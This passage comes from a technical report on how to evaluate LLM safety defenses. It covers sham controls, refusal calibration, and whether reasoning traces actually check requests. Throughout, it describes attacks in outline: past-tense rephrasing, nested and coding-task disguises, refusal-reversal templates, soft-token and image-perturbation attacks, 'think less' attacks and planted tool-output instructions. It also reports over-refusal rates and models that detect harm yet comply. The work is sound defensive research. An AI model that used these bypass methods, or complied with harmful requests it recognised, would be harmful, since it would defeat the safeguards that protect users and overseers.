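| Defense B | 20% | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Defense A only lowers the cutoff. A developer could get the same result by making the original model more cautious, without giving it a new way to recognize harm. Defense B separates the classes better. The difference H − F would not distinguish these effects, because it rises from 35 points to 51 under A and to 75 under B.

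One of Long and colleagues' combinations, a safety prompt plus further training, raised refusals of harmful requests on MOSSBench from 30% to 74%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 38%. By the same calculation, d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. With samples of this size, the decrease could be due to chance, but the combination clearly made the model more cautious, and there is no sign that it made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The best single system reminder, a set of example refusals and answers, did better, with a d′ of about 1.5.

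Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how much the wording of a system prompt affects c and d′. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight families of prompt, with priorities such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of detail. Prompt family accounted for about 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in c and 8% of that in d′. All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts. More detailed prompts lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41.

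The statistical tests compare the prompts with each other but leave out the condition with no prompt, so they can't show whether adding a safety prompt improves separation. The three frontier models were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests, and a human checker who reviewed 105 of their responses agreed with the automated labels on just 69%.

### Separation inside the model

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, compared safety prompts with no prompt, looking at the models' activations as well as their replies. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb and a format, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The harmful and harmless questions had nearly the same average length. They took the activations at the last token of each question in eight open chat models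 and reduced them to two dimensions.

A simple boundary separated most harmful questions from harmless ones even without a safety prompt. Three different safety prompts did not noticeably improve the separation. They tended to move both groups, especially the harmful questions, in a direction associated with refusal.

The models' replies suggest that safety prompts can help a model check whether a request is harmful. The official safety prompt for Llama 2 cut Orca 2's compliance with harmful questions from 54% to 2%, while raising its refusals of harmless ones only from 0% to 4%. Even without the prompt, Orca 2's activations distinguished the two groups, and the prompt made its replies depend on that distinction. The prompt therefore helped create a genuine check, at least for plain requests. Llama 2 itself, by contrast, complied with none of the harmful questions with or without the prompt,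 and the prompt raised its refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 21%.

The matched pairs are important because a model's internal separation of safe and unsafe examples is easy to misread. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026), text encoders seemed to detect safety from prompts alone, scoring between 0.68 and 0.83 on full datasets, where 0.5 is chance. The scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.55 when the safe and unsafe examples had matching prompts. If a defense increases internal separation, an evaluator therefore has to rule out topic, length and format before attributing the increase to harm.

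### Choosing the harmless requests

The most useful harmless requests resemble attacks in everything except the harm. A request for a soup recipe is a poor control because almost any defense will let it through.

XSTest, a common benchmark, contains harmless requests with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, but current models rarely refuse them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models it tested consistently refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, compared with 15% to 45% of those in a newer set called FalseReject. A defense could therefore make a model noticeably more cautious without changing its XSTest score much.

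The evaluator should also record which part of the system refused. On another difficult set, a classifier outside the model blocked 17.4% of harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. If the evaluator used the combined rate to test a new safety prompt, the result would include blocks by a classifier that the prompt may not affect.

Changing one word in a request often reveals what a defense responds to. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyberdefense competition, where every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

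Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, controlled for the effect of adding any word to a prompt. They inserted a word common in prompt-injection attacks into a harmless prompt, and a technical word of similar length into a copy. The attack word raised false refusals by up to 50%, but the control word did not. The defenses had therefore learned to react to particular words rather than to extra or unfamiliar text.

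They also put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 trained with StruQ, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. The undefended model refused 0.5% and 4%. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so a model can learn to use position to detect them. If an evaluator tested only late-placed attacks and single harmless questions, such a model would appear to tell them apart almost perfectly.

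Paraphrases provide another test, because if a model answers one version of a harmless request and refuses another, its decision depends on something other than harm. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, made about 10,000 harmless prompts, grouped by intent. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused 4.7% of them, but by the researchers' measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals strongly contradicted its answers to similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. These two percentages depend on how the measure weights differences in word representations, probabilities and perplexity. A simpler measure would count how often a model's decision changes within a group, with and without the defense.

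### Training on an unrelated handbook

Few published evaluations of safety defenses seem to include a sham version of the defense, such as a length-matched neutral prompt, an irrelevant policy or random text, even though these are easy to make. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) contains one of the most thorough examples.

The researchers' defense is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can add to a finished model. They trained it on about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that an AI model had written to illustrate Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. For the sham defense, they had a model write a handbook on careful work that didn't mention ethics, honesty or harm. They then used nearly the same process to turn the handbook into another 18,000 documents on subjects such as cooking and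 gardening. The two collections were almost equal in total length, and the researchers removed or limited stock phrases that were much more common in one than the other.

The table gives the change in the share of attacks that failed, in percentage points, for Qwen3.5-4B. The ranges cover three training runs.

| Attack | Success without defense | Safety prompt | Sham adapter | Constitution adapter |
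|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request rephrased in the past tense | 35% | +24 | +19 to +24 | +26 to +33 |
| Request hidden in a coding task | 25% | +24 | −17 to −5 | +21 to +24 |
| Request nested in a harmless-looking task | 24% | +20 | −28 to −15 | +21 to +22 |
| Fixed templates that try to reverse a refusal | 56% | +21 | −44 to −37 | +53 to +54 |
| Conversation that adapts over many turns | 95% | +5 | +3 to +7 | +15 to +22 |

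The sham adapter made the model less safe against three of the five attacks. This isn't very surprising, because further training on harmless text can erode a model's earlier safety training. But it means that training on tidy, well-written documents can't by itself explain why the constitution adapter stopped these three attacks.

The past-tense attack is an exception. The sham adapter gained 21 points on average and the constitution adapter 30, so about two thirds of the gain appeared without any safety content. Without the sham, a reader would probably have credited all 30 points to the constitution. The safety prompt's 5-point gain against adaptive conversations is also no larger than the sham adapter's, although a prompt and an adapter change a model in different ways.

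Comparing a defense only with a sham that damages the model can greatly exaggerate the defense's benefit. Against the fixed templates, the constitution adapter did 93 points better than the sham, but attacks had succeeded only 56% of the time on the undefended model. Both the defense and the sham therefore need to be compared with the undefended model.

Lowet and Kurzeja also used the sham adapter to improve the defense. They subtracted its weights from those of the constitution adapter to remove whatever the two had in common, such as writing style. This raised the gain against adaptive conversations to between 28 and 48 points. Applying the sham adapter in reverse by itself also weakened the model's defenses. This is evidence that the subtraction didn't help simply by adding refusals, as it might have if the sham adapter had learned not to refuse.

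Even so, part of the improvement looks like a safety shift, because the runs that stopped more attacks also refused more harmless requests. In the three runs, the subtracted adapter's gains against adaptive conversations were 29, 32 and 48 points, while its extra refusals on XSTest were 7, 16 and 35 points. A second type of add-on, which changes activations instead of weights, had the same ordering. Six runs are too few to be conclusive.

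### Neutral text and random damage

Lowet and Kurzeja also tested whether a safety prompt still works when it is far from the attack. They inserted up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about the history of horses between the prompt and the fixed-template attack. The prompt's protection weakened as the text grew longer, and eventually the model with the prompt did worse than the model with the same padding and no prompt. The constitution adapter, which acts at every token, remained largely effective.

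The book also affected how often the undefended model resisted these attacks. The model resisted 44.8% without padding, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens of horse history, and 35.9% with 65,536 tokens. An irrelevant text can therefore appear to add almost 8 percentage points of security or remove about 9, depending only on its length. An evaluator who added a long safety policy and found a gain of 8 points would need to test a sham text of equal length before attributing the gain to the policy.

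Similar controls are possible inside a model. Researchers often test whether certain components carry out refusal by switching them off and seeing whether the model stops refusing. In *SafeEvo* (2026), switching off the selected components of Qwen 2.5 7B raised attack success from 33% to 89%. Switching off an equal number of random components raised it to 64%, so more than half of the apparent effect could have come from general damage. In Llama 3 8B, switching off the selected components raised attack success from 48% to 91%, while switching off random ones raised it only to 49%, which is much stronger evidence that the selected components matter. Each model had only one random set, though, and another might have given a different result.

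It can be hard to decide what counts as an equal change. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) compared adjusting a selected set of features in a model's activations with changing the activations broadly. The selective method seemed better when the total size of the change was equal, but its change was concentrated in a single layer, while the broad change was spread over all layers. When the researchers also matched where the changes occurred, the advantage reversed. When they instead matched the methods by their effect on the target behavior, the methods showed no clear difference in jailbreak safety.

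### Four versions of the system

For a safety prompt, an evaluator could build four systems that differ as little as possible:

- The original model, with no defense.
- The model with the safety prompt.
- The model with a sham prompt of the same length, format and tone, about gardening for example, that gives no instruction to refuse anything.
- The model with the safety prompt's wording but a replaced policy, such as refusing all questions about gardening.

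If the model applies whatever policy it reads, it should refuse gardening questions under the replaced policy but not under the sham, and harmful requests should succeed about equally often under both. If harmful requests still fail under the replaced policy, any strict instruction to refuse may be enough to make the model more cautious. Gupta and Tanwisuth's eight prompt families come close to this test because they keep the requests the same and change the stated priority, but none of their prompts bans a harmless topic.

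Other defenses need different shams. For further training, the sham is the same amount of training on unrelated text. For a paraphraser, it could be a rewrite that changes as many words but keeps the suspicious part. For a guard model, it could be a filter that blocks requests at random, at the same rate as the guard blocks harmless ones. If the guard stops no more attacks than this filter, it isn't recognizing attacks.

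Each system should face the same fixed attacks and then attacks retuned specifically against it, with equal budgets. It should also receive ordinary harmless requests and ones that resemble the attacks. Let S be the sham. In the notation from the start of this report, the reported gain then splits into two parts:

ASR(M, A(M)) − ASR(M+D, A(M)) = [ASR(M, A(M)) − ASR(M+S, A(M))] + [ASR(M+S, A(M)) − ASR(M+D, A(M))].

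A defense's measured gain is the gain that the sham also produces plus what the safety content adds. Suppose fixed attacks succeed 90% of the time with no defense, 30% with the sham prompt and 2% with the real one. Of the 88-point gain, 60 points come from changing the input and 28 from the safety content. If retuned attacks then succeed 88% of the time against the sham and 85% against the real prompt, the safety content adds only 3 points of protection against an attacker who adapts.

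| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The sham stops fixed attacks as well as the defense does | The change to the input or model disrupted the attacks |
| The replaced policy works as well as the defense, and both beat the sham | Any instruction to refuse makes the model more cautious |
| The defense beats both, but d′ is no higher than without a defense | A safety shift |
| The defense beats both on fixed attacks, but not on retuned ones | The safety content has an effect that attackers can work around |
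| The defense beats both on retuned attacks, and d′ is higher | A genuine check, as far as these attacks can test it |

Real results will often fall between these rows, and small samples make them harder to interpret. An evaluator who wants the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 30% needs about 290 requests for each system, or fewer if outcomes on the same request are positively correlated across systems. Several different shams are better than one, because the horse book's effects show that no text is reliably neutral. The evaluator also has to compare d′ on the same requests, because it depends on their difficulty.

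A defense can pass all of these controls and still fail against a stronger attack. MELON would probably have outperformed a sham defense that reran the agent and ignored the result, but attackers who knew how MELON worked bypassed it 95% of the time.

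## Does reasoning before the answer do the checking?

A reasoning model can write several paragraphs of sensible safety analysis that have no effect on its answer. A written trace in which the model recalls a rule, compares the request with it and concludes that it should refuse may therefore not be a genuine check, although few defenses look more like one.

### Training a model to reason about a policy

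In late 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason over a written safety policy. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes two training stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to recall the relevant parts of the policy and reason about them in its trace. In the second, a judge model scores the answers, taking safety into account, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

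The hope is that a rule covers more cases than any list of attacks. A model that works out what a request would lead to, and compares that with the policy, should also recognize a harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise.

### More reasoning, fewer successful attacks

In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested a simple version of this idea on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's first reasoning models. They varied how much the models reasoned while keeping the weights and prompt the same, and did no adversarial training for the tasks. An attack therefore could not fail merely because the prompt around it had changed. But a longer reasoning trace puts more text between the attack and the answer, which could by itself make a brittle attack fail.

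Most of the tasks had an unambiguous rule. In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt told the model to ignore everything between two tags, and the attacker could write anything there. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, or the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. There were three main attacks:

- A many-shot attack filled the space with examples of the wrong answer the attacker wanted. This attack was fixed.
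- A second language model wrote an attack, learned how the target had responded, and tried again, up to 25 times.
- A soft-token attack used the model's weights to optimize numbers in place of words, like the embedding attack on Circuit Breakers.

Attacks succeeded less often as the model reasoned more, though more attacker effort raised the success rate. At any fixed level of effort, the many-shot attack's success rate fell toward zero as reasoning increased. Unusually, the times-seven attack's success rate first rose with reasoning and then fell. Zaremba and colleagues think it rose at first because a model with very little reasoning couldn't work out what the attacker wanted. In the web-page task, where planted text contained an instruction to output a set word, the attack success rate reached zero in most settings.

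The soft-token results are stronger evidence than the many-shot ones because the soft-token attacker retuned its attack to the model. It searched for soft-token values that maximized the probability of one of the model's own sampled reasoning traces followed by the wrong answer. With no limit on the size of these values, attacks with enough soft tokens soon succeeded almost every time. More reasoning still helped the defender in nearly all tasks, but it helped least when the arithmetic was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

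Attackers can also target the reasoning directly with a "think less" attack, which tries to make the model shorten its reasoning trace. This attack worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Operators can at least watch for unusually short traces. The other attacks mostly left the length of the reasoning unchanged, so they did not succeed by shortening it.

In the paper's most realistic test, forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, and tried to get replies that broke real content policies. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Replayed prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. So more reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed by people who adapted their attacks,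 but they still collected 20 working prompts at every level.

### Vague rules and altered images

When the requests were harmful in the ordinary sense, the models resisted a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks almost steadily better as they reasoned more. But when the attacking model could rewrite the request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute much of this to the grading. The attacker typically removed the harmful intent and asked for related information that has legitimate uses, which OpenAI's policy often allows. The grader then compared the reply with the original harmful request and counted the attack as a success. They compare the model to a judge, for whom more time makes a clear law easier to apply but doesn't make a vague law clear. Their explanation seems fair, but it also means we can't use this experiment to determine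 whether reasoning protects against a patient attacker with a harmful goal.

Images are a harder exception to explain away. The researchers showed a version of o1 pictures altered to fool Bard, an earlier Google model. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning they tried. This happened even though the rule was clear, since the model only had to name the object, and nobody had tuned the images against o1.

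### The training-coverage hypothesis

McDonald and colleagues propose that a model can apply a rule to an attacked input only if it can still make sense of that input. They hypothesize that extra computation at answering time improves robustness more when the training data better covers the components of the attacked data. It may be enough for the model to have learned to follow instructions and, separately, to read altered images, even if it has never seen the whole attack.

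They tested this on three related models that read images and text. LLaVA had no adversarial training, FARE had a light dose (changes of up to 2/255 per color value), and Delta2 had a heavy one (up to 8/255). The main test goes as follows:

1. The image contains a written insult, and the attacker wants the model to repeat it.
2. The attacker also alters the pixels, by up to 16/255, with 300 steps of PGD.
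3. The prompt tells the model to describe only the parts of the image that aren't text.
4. The researchers pre-fill the reply with a good description, so the model has already done what the instruction asks. It only has to avoid adding the insult.

The comparison prompt only asked for a description. The attacker's loss is higher when the model assigns the insult a lower probability, so a high loss is good for the defender.

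| Model | Loss after 100 steps, plain prompt | With safety instruction | Loss after 300 steps, plain prompt | With safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (no adversarial training) | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| FARE (light) | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 (heavy) | 13.5 | 21.2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction made the most robust model much harder to attack and the least robust one, LLaVA, easier. With only two runs per condition, part of LLaVA's decline may be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't help it. Having the right words already in the reply wasn't enough either. This is a problem for any defense that works by getting a model to write safety-minded text.

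A second experiment repeated part of the instruction up to five times, as a crude way of adding computation. With a very large pixel budget, the number of PGD steps needed to break Delta2 rose from 25 with no instruction to 63 with five copies, while the number for LLaVA rose from 6 to 7. This is indirect evidence about reasoning traces, because repeating a sentence isn't reasoning.

The researchers also let the models reason before answering on the 200 images made to fool Bard. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for LLaVA, from 56.0% to 65.5% for FARE and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2. McDonald and colleagues count the gains for FARE and Delta2 as significant but not LLaVA's, although FARE's gain was only six images larger than LLaVA's. Two much larger models without adversarial training are better evidence that reasoning helps less on attacked images when a model lacks that training. Llama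 3.2 Vision 90B gained 0.5 points on the attacked images and 5 on the unaltered ones, while Qwen 2.5 VL 72B gained 5 and 10.5.

Their last case is InternVL 3.5, a true reasoning model. It gained significantly from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after adversarial training of the part that reads images. On a picture of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that there wasn't one, and reasoned from that misreading to a wrong answer.

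### Predicting the answer before the trace begins

None of this shows whether the text of a trace causes the improvement when reasoning does seem to help. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) looked for the point at which the outcome becomes fixed. They tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 2,500 difficult harmful requests and several thousand harmless ones that resemble them. Four guard models voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

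They trained a simple classifier to predict that vote from the model's activations at the first token of the trace, before any reasoning was visible. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant answer, was 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the first word did little better than guessing. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply at the end.

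A model's answer can be predictable before the trace begins even if the model still uses the trace to reach it. A teacher can often predict from last year's grades who will pass an exam, but the pupils still have to work out the answers. Even a perfect safety check would be highly predictable, because whether a request is harmful depends on the request, which the model has finished reading before the trace begins. Ri and colleagues accept that an early signal isn't a failure in itself. To find out what the trace does, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the answer.

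### Cutting the trace short

For each request, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut trace. If q is the share of the eight answers that refuse, then

continuation variance = the average, over the traces, of 4q(1 − q).

A trace contributes 0 if all eight of its answers agree and 1 if they split four to four. If one of the eight is a refusal, the trace contributes 4 × 1/8 × 7/8 ≈ 0.44. If seven of the traces always lead to refusals and the eighth splits evenly, the continuation variance is 1/8, or 0.125. Tossing a fair coin for each answer would give 0.875 on average.

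The values for all four models were already below 0.2 after a fifth of the trace, and they fell further as the traces grew. Answers that share an opening therefore tend to agree. This doesn't quite show that a model stopped after a fifth of its reasoning would give the same answer as it would have at the end.

The researchers also looked for single passages that changed the outcome. Three frontier models labeled every sentence in the traces for 500 requests as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Only 15% to 34% of traces switched from one leaning to the other. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the trace cut off just before it and 100 from the trace cut off just after. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

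With 100 answers on each side, a shift from 50% to 60% would usually not count as significant, so some of these switches may have had small effects that the test missed. When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the answers toward the new stance 87% to 98% of the time, so traces can steer these models, though they seldom do.

Finally, Ri and colleagues compared each model with its reasoning on and off. Between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same majority outcome. When reasoning changed the outcome, Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. No model improved on both kinds of request, so reasoning mostly changed how readily these models complied, and it made three of the four less safe.

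### Holding the trace fixed

Yamaguchi and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They sampled five traces for each of 2,446 requests and five answers from each trace, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Then they compared the spread of scores across all 25 answers to a request with the spread among answers that shared one trace.

| Model | Average standard deviation, same request | Same request and trace |
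|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the decline comes from sample size, because five answers show less spread on average than 25. With scores of 0 and 1, this could shrink the average spread by a factor of up to about 2.4. It can't explain GPT-OSS-20B's 15-fold drop, or why some requests in every model went from a spread of about 0.5 to almost none. For those requests, different traces led to different answers, so the outcome wasn't settled before the trace began.

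Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such requests for each of two models to find where in the trace the outcome was settled. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and let the model write the rest ten times from each point. In the Llama model, which had learned by imitating the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was often fixed after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the spread of outcomes shrank gradually over the whole trace.

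For one request about identity theft, the Llama model's average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.98 when the first sentence of its reasoning trace treated the crime as the model's own puzzle to work out, and 0.00 when that sentence described someone else asking about the same crime. A second model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.00 and 0.13 with the same two sentences. The trace controls the answer here, but through wording unrelated to how harmful the request is, so it can cause a refusal without genuinely checking the request.

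The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest. Both report that once the model has written a trace, the outcome varies little. If a request has eight traces, four that always lead to refusal and four that always lead to compliance, its continuation variance is zero, as Ri and colleagues would expect. But the outcome still depends on which trace the model happens to write, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found.

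They looked closely at different requests. GPT-OSS-20B's average spread of 0.045 means that for most requests every trace ended the same way, which fits a signal readable at the first token. The gradual decisions come from 32 requests chosen because the traces disagreed. I think the request determines the outcome in most cases, and the reasoning determines it in some of the close ones. It's unclear whether deliberative alignment makes GPT-OSS-20B's decisions more gradual, since the model is also larger than the Llama one. Ri and colleagues also warn that models much larger than theirs may behave differently.

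### Recognizing harm without acting on it

Reasoning models can also detect that a request is harmful and still not refuse it. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on activations to estimate how likely a model was to refuse at each point in its reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

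Two interventions showed that the effect was causal. Cutting the reasoning short made the models refuse more often, and disabling about 3% of the attention heads, which carry information between tokens, brought attack success below 10%. The classifier learned to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary conversations, so it may partly have detected a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. Even so, the models had the relevant information and complied.

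Researchers can also plant text in a trace, as Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* The models usually recognized reasoning about the wrong question as irrelevant when asked to judge it, but tended to continue with it when it was planted in their own trace. Larger models were no better at recovering from short irrelevant passages, and were sometimes worse. Planting a sentence that told the model to think again helped only a little with these passages.

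The same pattern appeared when the passage planted in the middle of a harmless problem contained a harmful request and a jailbreak. The smallest model in each of three families gave the fewest harmful answers. An ordinary user can't write in a model's trace, but Yang and colleagues point out that some models search the web or run code while they reason, which could bring an attacker's text into the trace.

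### Nine attempts to improve the reasoning

Several research groups have developed defenses that try to make models safer through their reasoning traces, and Ri and colleagues tested nine of them. The first three in the table insert safety reminders while the model reasons, and the other six train the model further, mostly on examples of safety reasoning. The d′ values come from the formula in the section on control experiments, and are approximate because the rates average the votes of four guard models.

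| Defense | Qwen3-8B: complies with harmful | Refuses harmless | d′ | GPT-OSS-20B: complies with harmful | Refuses harmless | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.4 | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.8 |
| PSR | 86.9% | 6.1% | 0.4 | 29.8% | 42.7% | 0.7 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% | 11.0% | 0.4 | 21.3% | 49.2% | 0.8 |
| SafePath | 68.2% | 13.5% | 0.6 | 22.5% | 48.8% | 0.8 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.3 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 0.5 |
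| SafeKey | 56.3% | 28.0% | 0.4 | 71.0% | 19.4% | 0.3 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 0.1 | 54.6% | 46.7% | 0.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 0.6 | 18.8% | 52.3% | 0.8 |
| RAPO | 34.7% | 35.0% | 0.8 | 44.0% | 67.5% | −0.3 |
| STAIR | 53.8% | 45.3% | 0.0 | 26.4% | 68.6% | 0.1 |

On Qwen3-8B, eight of the nine defenses reduced harmful compliance but also increased refusals of harmless requests. STAIR cut harmful compliance by more than a third, but afterwards the model barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, as measured by d′.

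Ri and colleagues conclude that the defenses mostly move models along the trade-off between compliance and over-refusal. That is slightly too harsh for Qwen3-8B, whose d′ rose with SafePath, ThinkSafe and RAPO. With thousands of requests, the increases are too large to be chance. The improvement doesn't carry over to GPT-OSS-20B. With RAPO, it refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. With STAR-1 and SafeKey, it complied with over 70% of harmful requests, perhaps because training on other models' traces weakened what it had learned from deliberative alignment.

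The reminders didn't increase deliberation either. A trace that opens with a warning tends to continue in that vein, and in most cases the traces changed sides less often than before. In Olmo 3, the frequency of these changes fell by more than 60%.

### Answer-Then-Check

The answer to a disguised request tends to reveal the request's purpose. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a procedure called Answer-Then-Check. The model writes a short summary of the answer it would give, compares the summary with a safety policy, and then either answers or refuses. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. The team taught the procedure to two small models with about 80,000 examples, and then made a second version with reinforcement learning.

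The table gives attack success rates for Qwen 2.5 7B on a standard set of harmful requests, as judged by a classifier not used in training. All four attacks adapt to the target model's replies. "Ordinary safety training" used 262,000 examples from the main source of the Answer-Then-Check data, with normal answers and refusals.

| Attack | No defense | Ordinary safety training | Answer-Then-Check, trained on examples | With reinforcement learning |
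|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 67% | 40% | 8% | 1% |
| TAP | 73% | 52% | 10% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 63% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 74% | 24% | 3% | 3% |

The training examples included prompts from PAIR and GPTFuzzer but none from TAP or ReNeLLM, so the defense didn't work only on the attacks it was trained on. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 5.6% of harmless requests for the undefended model to 3.6% and 0.4% for the two defended versions. XSTest is an easy test for current models, but a general shift toward refusal would have raised the rate.

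The comparison with ordinary safety training is partly a sham control. A version of Answer-Then-Check trained on only 63,000 examples, all from the shared source, also beat ordinary safety training against several jailbreaks, which suggests that the procedure matters and not just the data. A stricter sham control would train the model to write a summary and an analysis of the same length without reaching a verdict.

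The size of the benefit depends on the judge. PAIR attacks on the first version succeeded 8% of the time according to the independent classifier, and 28% according to Llama Guard, the guard model that filtered the training data. The ranking of the defenses is much the same with either judge.

The best results, from the second version, provide the least evidence about checking. The team rewarded the model for a safe summary as well as a safe final answer. The model learned to write summaries that were already harmless, which leaves the check with little to catch. Whatever stops the attack now happens earlier, while the model is writing its first sentences, as we would expect from the findings on early signals.

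Cao and colleagues also built their own version of deliberative alignment. Two attacks succeeded against it 15% and 4% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the first version of Answer-Then-Check. Neither attack adapted to the model under test, so the small difference means little. The four attacks in the table do learn from replies, but nobody designed them to target Answer-Then-Check. An attacker who knew about the summary would look for requests that produce a harmful answer but an innocent-looking summary.

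### Checking actions against the user's task

For prompt injection, a model can use its reasoning trace to compare the agent's next action with the user's request, which the attacker can't edit. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize an email, and the email contains an instruction to make a payment. A filter has to judge whether the email looks suspicious, while a reasoning model can instead check whether making a payment follows from a request for a summary.

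RETA, a defense from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trains a model to check outside text by reasoning before it acts. After each piece of outside text, the model has to identify anything meant to redirect it and justify its next tool calls from the user's task alone. Training rewards the model for reasoning that meets these two requirements, for ignoring the planted task, and for completing the user's task.

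An early experiment separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on examples of attacks, once without reasoning and once with it, and tested both versions on AgentDojo.

| Qwen3-4B | User tasks completed without an attack | Unfamiliar fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
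| Training without reasoning | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| Training with reasoning | 54.6% | 4.2% | 27.5% |

Reasoning made a clear difference against unfamiliar fixed attacks. The adaptive attack ran on only 40 cases, so the fall from 40.0% to 27.5% amounts to five cases and could be chance.

The researchers attribute part of the remaining weakness to narrow training data. When they let another model generate attacks and rewarded it only for success, it settled on two templates. Training the defended model on those attacks raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore also rewards the attacking model for strategies not covered by its previous attacks. With this reward, the success rate of an unfamiliar attack fell from 50% to 20% over a training run, whereas without it the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The two runs started far apart and finished only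 five points apart, so the evidence for variety is weaker than the trends suggest. The results still fit the training-coverage hypothesis, with text instead of images.

The finished defense kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. The averages were 2.92% and 3.75% on its two models, equivalent to 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts. These are among the best results for any defense that relies on a model's own reasoning. In the same group's tests on Qwen3-4B, adaptive attacks on PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign had reached success rates of up to 50%.

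All six attackers could see only what the agent did, and He and colleagues ran the tests themselves. Nobody has yet used RETA's weights to search for planted text that defeats it, as *Claudini* did for Meta SecAlign. The attacker can't change the user's request, but the model that makes the comparison still reads the attacker's text just before it reasons. An attack could therefore target the comparison, by persuading the model that a payment is a normal part of summarizing an email.

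## Tests on unfamiliar but unoptimized inputs

An evaluator can test a defense without attacking it by taking requests that it handles correctly and changing something unrelated to harm, such as their language, topic, wording, source or position in the prompt. A defense that detects harm should give nearly the same verdicts, while one that has only learned what known attacks look like should start to miss harmful requests that look different and block harmless ones that look like attacks.

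An evaluator can run such a test with a translation or a second public dataset, without attack expertise, the model's weights or thousands of queries. But a bad score can have causes other than a shortcut, such as the model's poor command of the new language.

### The purple problem

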